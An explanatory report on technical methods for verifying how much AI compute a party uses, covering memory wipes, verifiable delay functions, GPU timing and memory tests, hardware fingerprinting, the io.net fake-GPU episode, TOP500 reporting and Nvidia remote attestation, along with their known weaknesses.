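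Some memory can't be wiped because it has to hold the eraser, its working space and the GPU drivers. Amodo Design expects to get this below 1 GiB. Solid-state disks are harder to wipe completely because they contain spare capacity that the computer can't normally reach. A prover willing to reprogram the disks' controllers could hide data there. One critic estimated that this would leave about 110 TB unwiped across a full rack.

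### Helpers inside the building

Bursuc and colleagues could assume that outside helpers were slow to reach because their device was small and near the verifier. In a data centre, the most obvious helper is the next tray, which is microseconds away. A prover could move hidden data there during the wipe and bring it back afterwards. Amodo Design therefore requires that all connected devices fill up at the same time, leaving no room for the hidden data. These devices include network switches, which also have some memory, and the company lists wiping them as an open problem.

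The time limit also restricts how far away the test equipment can be. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so the equipment that sends the questions has to be within 100 km of the server, and preferably in the same building. If the verifier sent questions from another continent and allowed 100 milliseconds for a reply, a machine in a different city from the server would have time to answer. The test is remote only in that the verifier can stay away after leaving the equipment on site.

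### What a wipe is for

A training run improves a model gradually over weeks, so it has to keep its progress from one day to the next. Suppose a prover says its chips only run approved models for customers, but secretly uses some of them to train a new model. If the verifier can have every rack wiped once a day and reloaded only with files the prover committed to in advance, the secret run loses whatever it had in memory. To continue the run, the prover would have to copy its progress out of the rack before each wipe and back in afterwards. Wipes are therefore most useful alongside network taps and bandwidth limits. The verifier also learns nothing about the prover's models from a wipe, so wipes are easier for a rival to accept than code inspections.

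Whether this is practical depends almost entirely on the disks. A 43-minute wipe once a day takes up 3% of the chips' time. A 24-hour wipe once a week would take up a seventh of their time and still leave six uninterrupted days for a secret run.

One proposal is to allow disks only outside the racks and reload approved models over a fast connection after each wipe. This would remove most of the delay and the hidden disk capacity, but the verifier would then have to monitor the separate storage. Amodo Design is considering similar layouts, as well as partial wipes that cover a different part of the system each time. Others have suggested cutting the power to clear ordinary memory, or having the verifier's own servers send random data over the fast links between racks, which might take minutes. These ideas are still untested.

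A more basic objection is that it's unclear why the verifier should care what a rack has in memory if it checks everything that leaves the rack. Supporters of wipes reply that such checks will never be perfect, and that a prover may find ways to leak data past them. A wipe would then limit how much hidden work could build up while a small leak went undetected. This seems right, but it makes wipes a backup to the checks on outgoing data.

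### Keeping the memory full

A verifier could also try to keep the prover's memory full all the time. An informal research note sketches this for a possible pause in AI development. The verifier fills a GPU's memory with random data and requests calculations on it so often that the GPU has no time for anything else. A prover who had deleted much of the data would have to rebuild it first and would answer late. A more ambitious version lets the GPU run one approved program in disguised form while the rest of its memory stays full.

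The author warns that the note may well contain major errors, calls the basic version "very brittle", and hasn't checked whether it would work at the speeds of a real H100. The version with an approved program depends on obfuscation, a form of cryptographic disguise that would slow the program down enormously. It may also be unnecessary, because the parties could instead turn the chips off, or have American and Chinese technicians set them up together in a place such as Greenland.

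A cheat can still make some use of memory that is full. Dziembowski and colleagues mention a theoretical result about "catalytic space", which is memory full of random data that a program may use as long as it restores the data at the end. The note's author thinks this probably doesn't help much in practice.

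## Can someone prove how long a computation took?

With ten times the machines, a prover can solve a batch of hash or matrix puzzles in about a tenth of the time, so a verifier can infer little from the solutions about how long the prover worked. To confirm that a computation took at least a week, the verifier needs a task that extra machines can't speed up because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

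### Time-lock puzzles

*Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) is about encrypting a message so that nobody can read it for a set time. Someone might want to seal an auction bid until the bidding closes, or a diary for fifty years. Encrypting the message with a short key and throwing the key away forces a reader to try possible keys until one works, but a hundred computers can search a hundred times as fast as one, and a lucky reader may find the key early. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner wanted a puzzle that many computers could not solve faster than one.

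Their solution was repeated squaring. The puzzle-maker multiplies two large secret primes to get a number N, and picks a starting number x and a number of steps T. The solver has to compute

y = x^(2^T) mod N

where "mod N" means keeping only the remainder after division by N. Squaring x once gives x^2, squaring the result gives x^4, and T squarings give x^(2^T). Nobody knows a way to skip ahead without the factors of N. A thousand computers are therefore no better than one, though a fast computer still beats a slow one. The number of steps is also exact, so luck plays no part, as it does in a hash puzzle.

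The puzzle-maker can skip most of the work, because anyone who knows the factors of N can shrink the exponent. Suppose N is 143, which is 11 × 13. The puzzle-maker divides the exponent by (11 − 1) × (13 − 1) = 120 and keeps the remainder. For T = 1,000, the exponent is 2^1000, which leaves a remainder of 16, so x^(2^1000) equals x^16 and the puzzle-maker can compute it with four squarings instead of the thousand that everyone else needs.

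A verifier who makes the puzzle can therefore check the answer with very little computation. This idea began as a test of hardware. *Towards uncheatable benchmarks* (Cai, Lipton and colleagues, 1993) proposed it to give buyers benchmark results they could trust. The customer sends a computer vendor a sequential puzzle of this type, and the vendor returns the answer as fast as it can. From the response time, the customer learns the speed of one processor, which is much less informative about an AI data centre than it was about a computer in 1993.

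### Proofs that anyone can check

The person who made a time-lock puzzle can use its secret factors to check the answer quickly, but anyone else has to repeat all the squarings or trust someone who knows the factors. A chain of hashes, where the prover hashes a number, then hashes the result, and so on, needs no secret factors, but the obvious way to check it is to repeat every hash.

Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan solved this problem in 2013 with a proof of sequential work. As in a proof of space, the prover labels a graph by hashing, commits to the labels and reveals a random sample for the verifier to check. The graph still contains a long path even after a sizable fraction of its points are removed, so a prover who fakes some labels still has to compute a long chain of real ones. Cohen and Pietrzak found a version with a simpler graph in 2018.

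Random checks catch a prover who fakes many labels, but they will almost certainly miss a single fake label in a billion. Faking one label saves almost no time, but it changes the labels that depend on it, including the final output. The prover can therefore produce many different outputs that all pass the checks.

*Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2019) defined a stricter tool, the verifiable delay function (VDF). Computing a VDF takes a set number of sequential steps, anyone can check the result quickly, and each input has only one output that will pass the check.

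The single output matters most for lotteries. Suppose a lottery computes its winning number from the day's closing share prices. A trader could try to get a better number by nudging a few prices just before the close, but if the computation takes an hour, the market will have closed before the trader can learn which nudges would help. But with a proof of sequential work, whoever ran the computation could repeatedly fake a label near the end until the number suited them. A proof of sequential work is enough for a verifier who only wants evidence that time has passed.

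### Wesolowski's proof

Pietrzak (2018), in *Simple Verifiable Delay Functions*, and Wesolowski (2020), in *Efficient Verifiable Delay Functions*, independently turned repeated squaring into a VDF by adding a short proof that y is correct. Wesolowski's version works like this:

1. The prover computes y with T squarings and sends it to the verifier.
2. The verifier picks a large prime l at random.
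3. The prover divides 2^T by l, which gives a quotient q and a remainder r, so that 2^T = q × l + r. It sends the proof π = x^q mod N.
4. The verifier works out r for itself and accepts if π^l × x^r mod N equals y.

An honest prover always passes, because (x^q)^l × x^r = x^(ql + r) = x^(2^T).

In a small example, N = 143, x = 2 and T = 5. The five squarings give 4, 16, 113, 42 and 48, so y = 48. The verifier picks l = 5. Since 2^5 = 32 = 6 × 5 + 2, the quotient is 6 and the remainder is 2. The prover sends π = 2^6 = 64. The verifier computes 64^5 mod 143 = 12 and 2^2 = 4. Their product is 48, which matches y.

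To pass with a wrong y, the prover would have to find an l-th root of its error, meaning a number that gives the error when raised to the power l. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible modulo a large N unless the prover knows N's factors. The one easy case is an error of −1, so Wesolowski's scheme treats a number and its negative as the same. The prover must also fix y before it learns l. Computing l from a hash of x and y removes the need for back-and-forth messages and lets anyone check the proof later.

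At a realistic size of T = 2^40, the prover does about 1.1 trillion squarings, while the verifier needs fewer than a thousand multiplications modulo N. The quotient q would be far too long to write down, but the prover can build up x^q as it does the division, which adds about 5% to its work. For a 2,048-bit N, Wesolowski's proof takes up 0.25 KB and Pietrzak's takes up 10 KB, but Pietrzak's rests on older assumptions.

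### Who knows the factors?

This fails if the prover knows the factors of N, because it could then compute y right away. A verifier testing a single prover can create N itself and keep the factors secret. But other people then have to trust the verifier, because it could produce false results that look valid.

Everyone can trust the proof only if nobody knows the factors of N. Several parties can create N together without any of them learning the factors. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, planned to do this, but an outside audit found an attack on the procedure, according to *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot* by Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues. Wesolowski suggests replacing arithmetic modulo N with a structure called a class group. Class groups have no secret factors to leak, but researchers have studied the assumptions behind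 them less.

Someone might also factor N. In September 2026, Weis announced in *RSA-896* (2026) that he had factored an 896-bit challenge number with the AI model Claude. It was the second factoring record in 16 days, but Ivezic explains in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) why non-quantum computers still cannot factor 2,048-bit numbers. A later rumour that Claude had broken RSA-2048 was false, as Rakt reported in *Claude n'a pas cassé le chiffrement RSA-2048* (2026). A verifier can add a further safety margin by creating a new N for each test, because the prover would then have to factor it before the test ended.

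### Who has the fastest hardware?

A VDF counts steps, so the verifier must assume a speed to convert the result into time. Speeds are hard to predict, as Rivest found with a puzzle he set in 1999 to decide when MIT would open a time capsule. It required about 80 trillion squarings, which were meant to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer, solved it in April 2019 after more than three years of computing on an ordinary PC processor. A second team finished in May after two months, using a programmable chip (an FPGA), according to Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*. Both still had to do all the squarings, but a single squaring had become much faster than Rivest predicted, as he told MIT CSAIL in *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*.

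The second team's hardware was about 20 times as fast as Fabrot's. It would take about 20 hours to do 2^40 squarings, while Fabrot's would take about 16 days. A verifier who assumed that the prover had a PC could therefore mistake 20 hours of work for 16 days. The safe approach is to assume the fastest hardware anyone could plausibly build, although an honest prover with ordinary chips will then take much longer than the minimum time it can prove.

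*Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* considers attackers' financial incentives. A VDF that nobody can parallelise may still fail if an attacker can profit by buying faster hardware. A government hiding a training run might buy such hardware even if it expected no profit.

The proof also gives no upper limit on time, since the prover could pause halfway without changing the result. The verifier can establish an upper limit only by timing the response on its own clock, starting when it sends the challenge.

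### MinRoot

Ethereum's experience shows how uncertain the "no parallel shortcut" assumption can be. Ethereum uses a random number to choose who proposes new blocks, and participants contribute to that number in turn. The last participant can try several contributions and pick the most favourable. A VDF would prevent this by making the outcome too slow to compute before the contribution is due.

After the trouble with creating N, the Foundation turned to a function with no secret factors, which *MinRoot* (Khovratovich, Maller and Tiwari, 2022) had proposed. The function repeatedly takes a root modulo a prime of about 256 bits. Its designers aimed for a function that nobody could compute more than twice as fast as the standard implementation, even with a practically unlimited number of processors. A hardware company had already designed a chip for it.

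In April 2023 the Foundation invited outside cryptographers to examine MinRoot for three days. *Analysis of MinRoot* (Leurent, Mennink and colleagues, 2023) reported that a very large number of processors working together could compute a single root several times faster than the designers had thought possible. This broke the security claim in theory, but whether anyone could build such a machine is unclear, because the analysis ignored the time the processors would need to communicate. *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) found that two other candidates, VeeDo and Sloth++, relied on the same false assumption.

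Herold and colleagues, who made up the Foundation's cryptography team, concluded that they could not recommend VDFs for Ethereum at present. They pointed out that cryptographers have decades of experience attacking hash functions and ciphers, but very little experience looking for small speedups from wasteful amounts of parallel hardware. This inexperience is a concern for a verifier of AI compute because the prover may own 100,000 chips.

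There is stronger evidence that repeated squaring modulo N is hard to speed up. Cryptographers have studied it since the 1990s, and Biryukov and colleagues cite a proof that, for a broad class of methods, speeding it up is as hard as factoring N. But the proof covers only the number of steps, and faster circuits could still reduce the time each squaring takes.

### What a time proof says about AI training

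Training is partly sequential, because each update to a model starts from the result of the previous one. But each update consists of an enormous number of operations that the chips carry out in parallel, and these account for nearly all of the FLOP.

A VDF doesn't measure this parallel work. A single chain of squarings occupies a tiny part of one chip, and a data centre with 100,000 chips can't finish it any sooner than one of those chips could. A developer who trains a model on all 100,000 chips for 29 days could produce the same 29-day proof as a hobbyist with one chip. The proof also has no connection to the training, since the prover can run the squarings on a separate machine while the AI chips do something else or sit idle.

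Monfared and colleagues try to avoid the first problem by running many independent chains on a GPU at once. The number of chains that finish on time then gives some indication of the chip's parallel capacity. But the squarings, like hashes, run on the GPU's ordinary cores. The prover could also divide the chains among several machines, because no chain depends on another. Monfared and colleagues rate the difficulty of outsourcing this test as medium, compared with high for their hash puzzle and their memory test.

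A VDF is of little use for estimating training compute, but researchers have proposed it for several supporting roles. Monfared and colleagues would use it mainly to discourage provers from preparing answers in advance or spreading the work over many machines. A fresh nonce already prevents early preparation in an ordinary puzzle. The VDF also prevents a prover who starts late from catching up by borrowing more machines, so a timely answer shows that at least one fast processor worked on the challenge for most of the allotted time.

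Slow functions can also strengthen memory and storage tests. Boneh and colleagues describe a server that stores a file in an encoded form that is slow to compute but quick to decode. If the server keeps only the original file, it can't rebuild a requested block in time to answer. This would help against a prover who uses many GPUs to recompute missing data, but not against one who fetches the block from another machine.

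The lottery application of verifiable delay functions (VDFs) could also be useful when two rival states need a random number, for example to choose which records to inspect. Each state can contribute a value, and they then run the combination through a VDF. The delay prevents the side that contributes last from working out in time which value would favour it.

Boneh and colleagues also propose using a VDF as a timestamp. The prover starts the squarings from the fingerprint of a record, so a long chain is evidence that the record is old. They call this use fragile, because someone with hardware ten times as fast could make a month-old forgery look ten months old. A developer can avoid this problem for training records by sending the regulator an ordinary commitment on the day it makes the record.

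## What have performance tests on real AI chips shown?

Performance tests have to work on real chips, which run hot, switch between programs and differ slightly from one unit to the next. In 2026, Monfared and colleagues ran a hash puzzle, a matrix puzzle, a batch of VDF chains and a memory test on Nvidia GPUs to find out whether the timing of the answers reveals what a GPU is doing.

How much a verifier needs such tests depends on what else it can trust. Monfared and colleagues describe four cases, using "host" for the computer that controls the GPU:

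1. The verifier trusts neither the host nor the GPU, and the prover may have altered the software on both.
2. The host has a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of its processor, which can send the challenges and record the times. The GPU remains untrusted.
3. The host and the GPU both run in a secure mode provided by the manufacturer.
4. The verifier trusts the whole host but not the GPU.

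The study focuses on the first case, which is the hardest. Timing tests may also help in the other three, because a secure mode can keep a customer's work private without recording how much of the GPU that work used.

### Sharing a chip with a language model

The hash puzzle and the VDF chains ran on a T4, a small, older data-centre GPU. The hash puzzle's solving times followed the exponential distribution that theory predicts, while the VDF chains' times varied much less.

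Monfared and colleagues then ran the tests while language models were running on the same GPU. TinyLlama, which used about 2 GB of memory, slowed the hash puzzle moderately, and Qwen2.5-7B, which used about 9 GB, slowed it more. The models also slowed the VDF chains. The size of that slowdown depended partly on whether a model relied on the GPU's ordinary cores, where the squarings run, or on its matrix units.

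The matrix puzzle ran on an H100 and competed with the models for the matrix units. Larger models again caused longer delays. The matrix puzzle is the most relevant of the three for detecting AI work, because a program that uses only the ordinary cores should delay it much less.

A slow answer can therefore mean that the chip is also running another program. But this test works only if the verifier knows how fast an idle chip of the same kind would answer, and if the prover leaves the other program running. A prover who pauses that program while solving the puzzle will answer on time. The verifier can respond by sending puzzles continuously, but this also keeps the chip from its permitted work.

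The verifier also cannot tell which program caused a delay, because a declared chatbot and an undeclared one of the same size would slow the puzzle in much the same way.

### Sixty gigabytes of test data

The memory test gave the clearest result. The verifier has the prover store a large block of random data in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory. After a random wait of up to two minutes, the verifier sends fresh nonces. The GPU combines them with the stored data in a calculation that reads from unpredictable memory locations. The verifier then checks the answer and how long it took.

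If the prover has moved the data to the host's ordinary memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a much slower connection. With 60 GB of test data on an H100, this added more than 350 milliseconds. Monfared and colleagues called the two sets of response times "trivial to distinguish". The difference was still clear when they ran the test over a network, and when they read through the data shortly before the challenge.

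Researchers also ran the test with language models on the GPU. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, didn't fit alongside the test data, so some of that data spilled into the host's memory and the answers came back late. A smaller model can go unnoticed, because an H100 with 80 GB has about 20 GB left after storing the test data, which is enough for a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter.

An honest user loses the same 60 GB, so the test is best suited to chips that are supposed to be idle or that run only small models.

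The 350-millisecond difference lets a verifier tell whether data is in the GPU's own memory or its host's. However, a neighbouring H100 could hold the data and respond with very little extra delay. To rule this out, the verifier would have to test all the prover's GPUs at once, which requires knowing how many there are.

### What the tests cost

Monfared and colleagues ran each test for ten minutes alongside language models to compare the overheads. The puzzles and the VDF chains ran continuously, and the memory test ran at random intervals.

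| Test | Part of the GPU it occupies | Extra power | Difficulty of outsourcing, as rated in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Ordinary cores and memory | Continuous | High |
| VDF chains | Ordinary cores | Continuous | Medium |
| Matrix puzzle | Matrix units | Continuous | Medium |
| Memory test | High-bandwidth memory | Negligible | High |

The continuous tests noticeably reduced how many words the language models could produce per second. The memory test barely affected their speed, as long as the models fit in the remaining memory.

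The outsourcing ratings are judgements, and the one for the matrix puzzle is doubtful. The study's summary table lists it as medium, but the text describes the puzzle's resistance to outsourcing as "very high".

Monfared and colleagues acknowledge the bigger gaps in their work. They didn't set pass/fail thresholds for particular hardware, and they didn't measure how often an honest prover would fail the tests or a dishonest one would pass.

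Nobody in the experiments tried to cheat. The researchers moved the test data out of the GPU's memory themselves, and the language models ran openly. The results show that the timing differences exist, but a cheating government with skilled engineers would try to shrink them.

### Identifying a GPU by its rounding

A timing test is hard to interpret if the verifier doesn't know what kind of chip is running it. Looking at rounding errors is one way to find out.

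GPUs of different designs add numbers in different orders, and rounding can make the order affect the total. The same model given the same input can therefore produce slightly different outputs on each. For example, suppose a computer keeps three digits of every result and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

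In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024), Zhang, Foerster and colleagues used these differences to identify the hardware behind an AI service. One of their methods searches for images on the border between two categories. The model may label such an image a frog when it runs in one number format and a plane when it runs in another. This method could tell some pairs of GPUs apart but was impractical for large language models.

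Researchers asked a model for random words, collected the scores it gave to each possible next word, and trained a simple classifier to recognise patterns in the scores' digits. In one experiment, the classifier had to choose among 18 combinations of three GPU models, two number formats and three versions of the software. After 256 requests, it was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. All of its errors involved one number format, FP16, and it made none with the other, BF16.

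It did even better in a setup closer to a commercial service. It distinguished an L40 from an A40 with 98.5% accuracy, regardless of the software settings. In another test, it distinguished an H100 from three other types of GPU with over 90% accuracy, but the H100s also split the AI model between them differently from the other GPUs, which may have made them easier to identify.

All these results depend on the tester knowing the model and running it on each candidate GPU beforehand. When Zhang and colleagues tested their classifier on language models it had not been trained on, its accuracy fell to between 23% and 60%, where guessing would score 25%. In those tests, the classifier only had to identify the number format, which is easier than identifying the GPU.

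This is a problem for a regulator, because the most powerful models are secret. A developer might agree to run a public model for the test, but the regulator would learn only what hardware ran that model.

The method also can't distinguish between some GPUs with similar internals, such as the Quadro RTX 8000 and the GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, which gave the same results. Two GPUs of the same model would normally give the same results too, so the method can't tell one H100 from another. It has to be calibrated separately for each batch size, the number of requests that the service handles at once. A provider who doesn't want to be identified can add a little random noise to the scores.

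Monfared and colleagues propose building rounding differences into their memory test. The GPU would have to derive a key from its own rounding errors and use it to scramble the stored data, so a different GPU model would produce the wrong answer or take longer. They don't consider this a secure way to tie the test to the hardware.

### Checking the program and the GPU together

A verifier may also want to know that a GPU is running one particular program and nothing else. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) showed in *SAGE* a way to check this on an A100, the H100's predecessor, without using any secret stored in the GPU.

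The GPU runs a program that computes a checksum (a short summary) of the program's own code, starting from fresh random numbers. The program uses all of the GPU's core clusters and as much of their fastest storage as it can. Changing the program should make the checksum wrong, and adding instructions to correct it should make the answer late, because the GPU has no spare capacity to run them.

The margins are tiny. The unaltered program took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the researchers set the limit at 0.4964 seconds. When they added one useless instruction to the program's main loop, the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds. They estimate that a GPU running the unaltered program would exceed the limit about once in 200 tries, in which case the verifier repeats the test.

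Internet delays vary by much more than the 0.2 milliseconds between 0.4964 and 0.4966 seconds, so the verifier's program has to run on the same machine as the GPU. Ivanov and colleagues put it in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that can be checked remotely, on the host's processor. This method doesn't need a secure GPU, but it relies on a secure host processor.

The verifier must also know the exact GPU model and its clock speed in advance. SAGE doesn't identify individual chips, since any A100 should produce the same checksum in the same time. If a machine contains several GPUs, Ivanov and colleagues suggest that the verifier check them one after another and keep control of those already checked.

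The fastest version of the program lacks a defence that SAGE needs against a prover who keeps a clean copy of the program for the checksum to read. Adding the defence reduced the GPU's utilisation to 75%, which leaves spare capacity that a cheating prover could use. Another version restored utilisation to 100%, but the host's Intel processor needed 39 minutes to check an answer that the GPU had produced in 12 seconds. The researchers think manufacturers could do better, because they know hardware details that outsiders have to work out.

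### Telling identical chips apart

To confirm that a chip hasn't been swapped for another of the same model, a verifier needs to measure something that differs between the two. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how long each of a GPU's core clusters takes to reach different parts of the GPU's memory. These times reflect the chip's physical layout, so together they form a kind of fingerprint.

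The fingerprint was very stable. When an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU with 170 core clusters, ran at full load for six hours, its times typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles. The method also revealed the type of chip. The B200, for example, consists of two joined pieces of silicon, and reaching across the join took an extra 30 cycles.

The evidence that the fingerprint distinguishes individual chips is weaker. A classifier separated an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 without error, but these are different products with different numbers of core clusters. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier studies for the claim that two GPUs of the same model also differ.

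The method is meant for customers who rent a GPU and can run their own program on it, but a treaty verifier would usually have to rely on timings reported by the prover. The verifier would also need a fingerprint taken earlier, when it was sure which chip it was measuring.

Differences between individual chips complicate the speed tests too. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) finds that speed differs between two nominally identical workstation GPUs. A fair pass mark has to leave a margin for this difference, and a dishonest prover can use the same margin.

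### The fake GPUs of io.net

Large-scale cheating has already happened. The company io.net runs a market where people rent out their GPUs, and in spring 2024 it also offered suppliers rewards, which many expected to receive in a new cryptocurrency. Anyone who could make one computer look like a hundred GPUs could have collected rewards for all of them.

In April 2024, people tried to connect about 1.8 million fake GPUs to the io.net network, according to its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid (The Block, *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*). The network had recently reported more than half a million devices. The company ran tests and declared 120,000 of them verified, but suppliers had found ways to fool the tests too. Protos reported a final count of around 12,000 real, active GPUs (*Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for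 airdrop*).

Honest suppliers who hadn't installed a security update that io.net had just released also disappeared from the count, so the drop doesn't show that nine out of ten verified devices were fake. cryptoeazy (2024) reported that active connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000 partly for this reason. All the figures also come from io.net, which had a strong incentive to blame attackers for its inflated numbers.

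Software added to check for fake GPUs can introduce bugs of its own. The breach happened while the company was introducing puzzles to catch fake GPUs, and cryptoeazy traced it to weaknesses created during that work.

io.net now has each device solve a hashing puzzle every hour, which normally takes up to 15 minutes. The company also checks each device's memory size, because GPUs with different amounts of memory can hash at similar speeds. It warns suppliers that a correctly configured device will occasionally fail by bad luck.

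Other compute markets use or have proposed similar checks. Chutes has its suppliers' GPUs do timed matrix multiplications, and says this prevents anyone from passing off a weak GPU as a stronger one. Boniardi, Bishop and Haire, who work for a market called Lilypad, found in *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (2025) that repeating a job on another GPU and comparing the results exactly doesn't work, because of rounding differences. They proposed comparing results approximately and profiling how the GPU behaves during the job. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) lists duplicate jobs and random tests with known answers among the usual checks, and adds TEEs as a defence against misidentified devices.

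There is little public evidence on how well these checks work, and most of it comes from the markets themselves, which benefit from appearing secure. Like Chia's checks, these only have to make cheating unprofitable.

### LINPACK and the TOP500 list

Even an honest owner can't always make thousands of chips available to test together. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* cites a study of 155,410 GPUs at the Chinese company Alibaba, which could allocate only 68% of them until it introduced a better system. Some sat idle because they were scattered across machines or lacked enough ordinary processors to go with them, and the company held others in reserve.

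Supercomputer owners have been testing whole machines for decades. The TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, has appeared twice a year since 1993. It ranks them by LINPACK, a benchmark that solves a huge system of linear equations. For n equations with n unknowns, the standard method takes about

(2/3) × n^3 + 2 × n^2

operations, and dividing this number by the running time gives the speed. With 20 million equations, the total is about 5.3 × 10^21 operations. A machine that does 10^18 per second needs about an hour and a half.

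Checking the solution is much quicker. The program puts the computed values back into the equations and tests whether the two sides agree, apart from small rounding errors. This takes about 8 × 10^14 operations, which the same machine could do in a thousandth of a second. The rules forbid faster methods of solving the equations and arithmetic at lower precision, because the formula would then count operations the machine never did.

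But the owner or manufacturer usually runs the benchmark and submits the result. The list's compilers compare submissions with other information, contact some of the sites and reserve the right to verify results themselves. The benchmark has no secret challenge with a deadline, so the list relies partly on trust and on submitters' wish to avoid the embarrassment of being caught cheating. LINPACK is also a poor guide to AI performance because it requires 64-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does at less than a tenth of the speed it reaches in AI work.

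A bigger weakness is that nobody has to take part. China's Sunway TaihuLight led the list from 2016 to 2018, and by 2019 China had more machines on it than any other country. The owners of Chinese machines then stopped submitting their best ones. In November 2021, a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a major award in supercomputing, for a simulation on a new Sunway machine that wasn't on the list. In 2022, the American machine Frontier became the first on the list to exceed 10^18 operations per second, although two Chinese machines had reportedly done so the year before.

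Observers usually attribute the silence to American sanctions on Chinese supercomputing centres, which gave their owners a reason not to publicise what they had built. Outsiders learned what the new Sunway machine could do from papers by the scientists who used it. From the list alone, they would have concluded that Chinese supercomputing had stalled.

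## Can a chip vouch for itself?

Two GPUs of the same model give the same answers in almost the same time, so puzzles and benchmarks are poor at telling them apart. A secret key inside each chip makes this much easier. The chip uses its key to sign a statement about what device it is and what software it runs, and a verifier anywhere can check the signature. This is called remote attestation, and recent data-centre GPUs offer it.

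Digital signatures use a pair of matching keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and signs messages with it. Anyone who has the public key can check that a message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has changed it since.

### From a secret key to a signed report

Nvidia's attestation is part of a protected mode, which the company calls confidential computing and first offered on the H100. Nvidia has published few technical details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how it works from driver code, patents and experiments on an H100. The main steps are:

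1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique private key into each GPU. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.
2. When the GPU starts up, it loads its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) in stages and checks Nvidia's signatures on it. It then mixes its built-in secret with fingerprints of the firmware to create a second key, the attestation key. Different firmware therefore produces a different key.
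3. The verifier sends a nonce.
4. The GPU returns a report that contains the nonce and 64 records, each with the fingerprint of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It signs the report with the attestation key.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates behind it, and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them. It then compares the fingerprints with the values Nvidia has published for that version of the firmware and driver.

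The five certificates form a chain, in which the key in each certificate signs the next. The chain starts with Nvidia's root certificate, which the verifier has to trust without further proof. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate because the prover's software could supply a false one.

The GPU can run in protected mode only if the host computer has an Intel or AMD processor that can create a confidential virtual machine, a software computer whose memory the host's owner can't read. That processor signs its own report about the software loaded at launch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the GPU releases the keys for a protected session only after its certificates pass the check. According to Intel, when an Intel processor works with an Nvidia GPU, the two companies each run a separate service to check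 the reports.

### From one chip to a rack

Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs, and Nvidia has only gradually extended the protected mode beyond one. On the H100's generation, Hopper, the mode could cover a server with eight GPUs but didn't encrypt the data passing between them. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts that data, according to Nvidia's white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

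Nvidia's current generation of AI chips is Rubin. Its main product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia says it is in full production and describes it as the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack. A training run on 100,000 GPUs would still need about 1,400 of these racks, so the verifier would also have to check the connections between them.

The protected mode barely slows the chips' arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured matrix multiplication on a B300, a Blackwell GPU, at 99.8% of its normal speed. But data moved between the GPU and its host at about a fifth of the normal rate, and a server running language models produced 13–27% less output. Changes to the software recovered much of the loss. Most of these figures come from single measurements, and none cover training, but they suggest a regulator could require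 the protected mode without making the chips much less useful.

### What a valid report shows

The claims in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* include the GPU's model, a unique identifier, its firmware and driver versions, whether its debugging features are on, and whether the nonce in the report matches the one the verifier sent. If every check passes, and nobody has stolen a key, the verifier knows that a genuine GPU of that model is running that firmware now.

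Attestation is much better than puzzles for counting chips because each chip has a unique identifier. If a prover returns 10,000 valid reports with 10,000 different identifiers, that is good evidence that it has access to at least 10,000 genuine GPUs, though it may have borrowed some of them. People on io.net tried to make one computer pose as many GPUs, but doing that here would require 10,000 different keys.

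As with puzzles, this is only a lower bound, because a chip that the prover leaves out sends no report.

A report also describes only the chip's current state. The protected mode is a setting that takes effect when the GPU resets, so a developer could train a secret model in ordinary mode on Monday, reset the chips, and produce perfect reports on Tuesday. Even frequent reports leave gaps unless the verifier can tell whether the chip has reset between them.

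The GPU's fingerprints cover its own firmware and driver, but not the AI program, which runs in the confidential virtual machine. To learn about that program, the verifier needs the host processor's report, which covers what the virtual machine loaded at launch. If the approved software later downloads and runs something else, the original fingerprint stays the same.

A report also doesn't contain a count of FLOP. H100s have performance counters that track operations, according to a RAND analysis cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). But Nvidia switches off its performance counters in the full protected mode, because they could reveal what a customer's program is doing. So a verifier currently can't get both trustworthy reports and the chip's own record of how much work it did.

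### When the prover owns the machine

Chip makers designed confidential computing mainly for customers who rent computers and don't want the cloud company to see their data. The cloud company is a separate business that would lose customers if they caught it spying. In AI verification, the prover may own the machine, choose its software and benefit from a false report. It may also be a government with its own chip laboratories.

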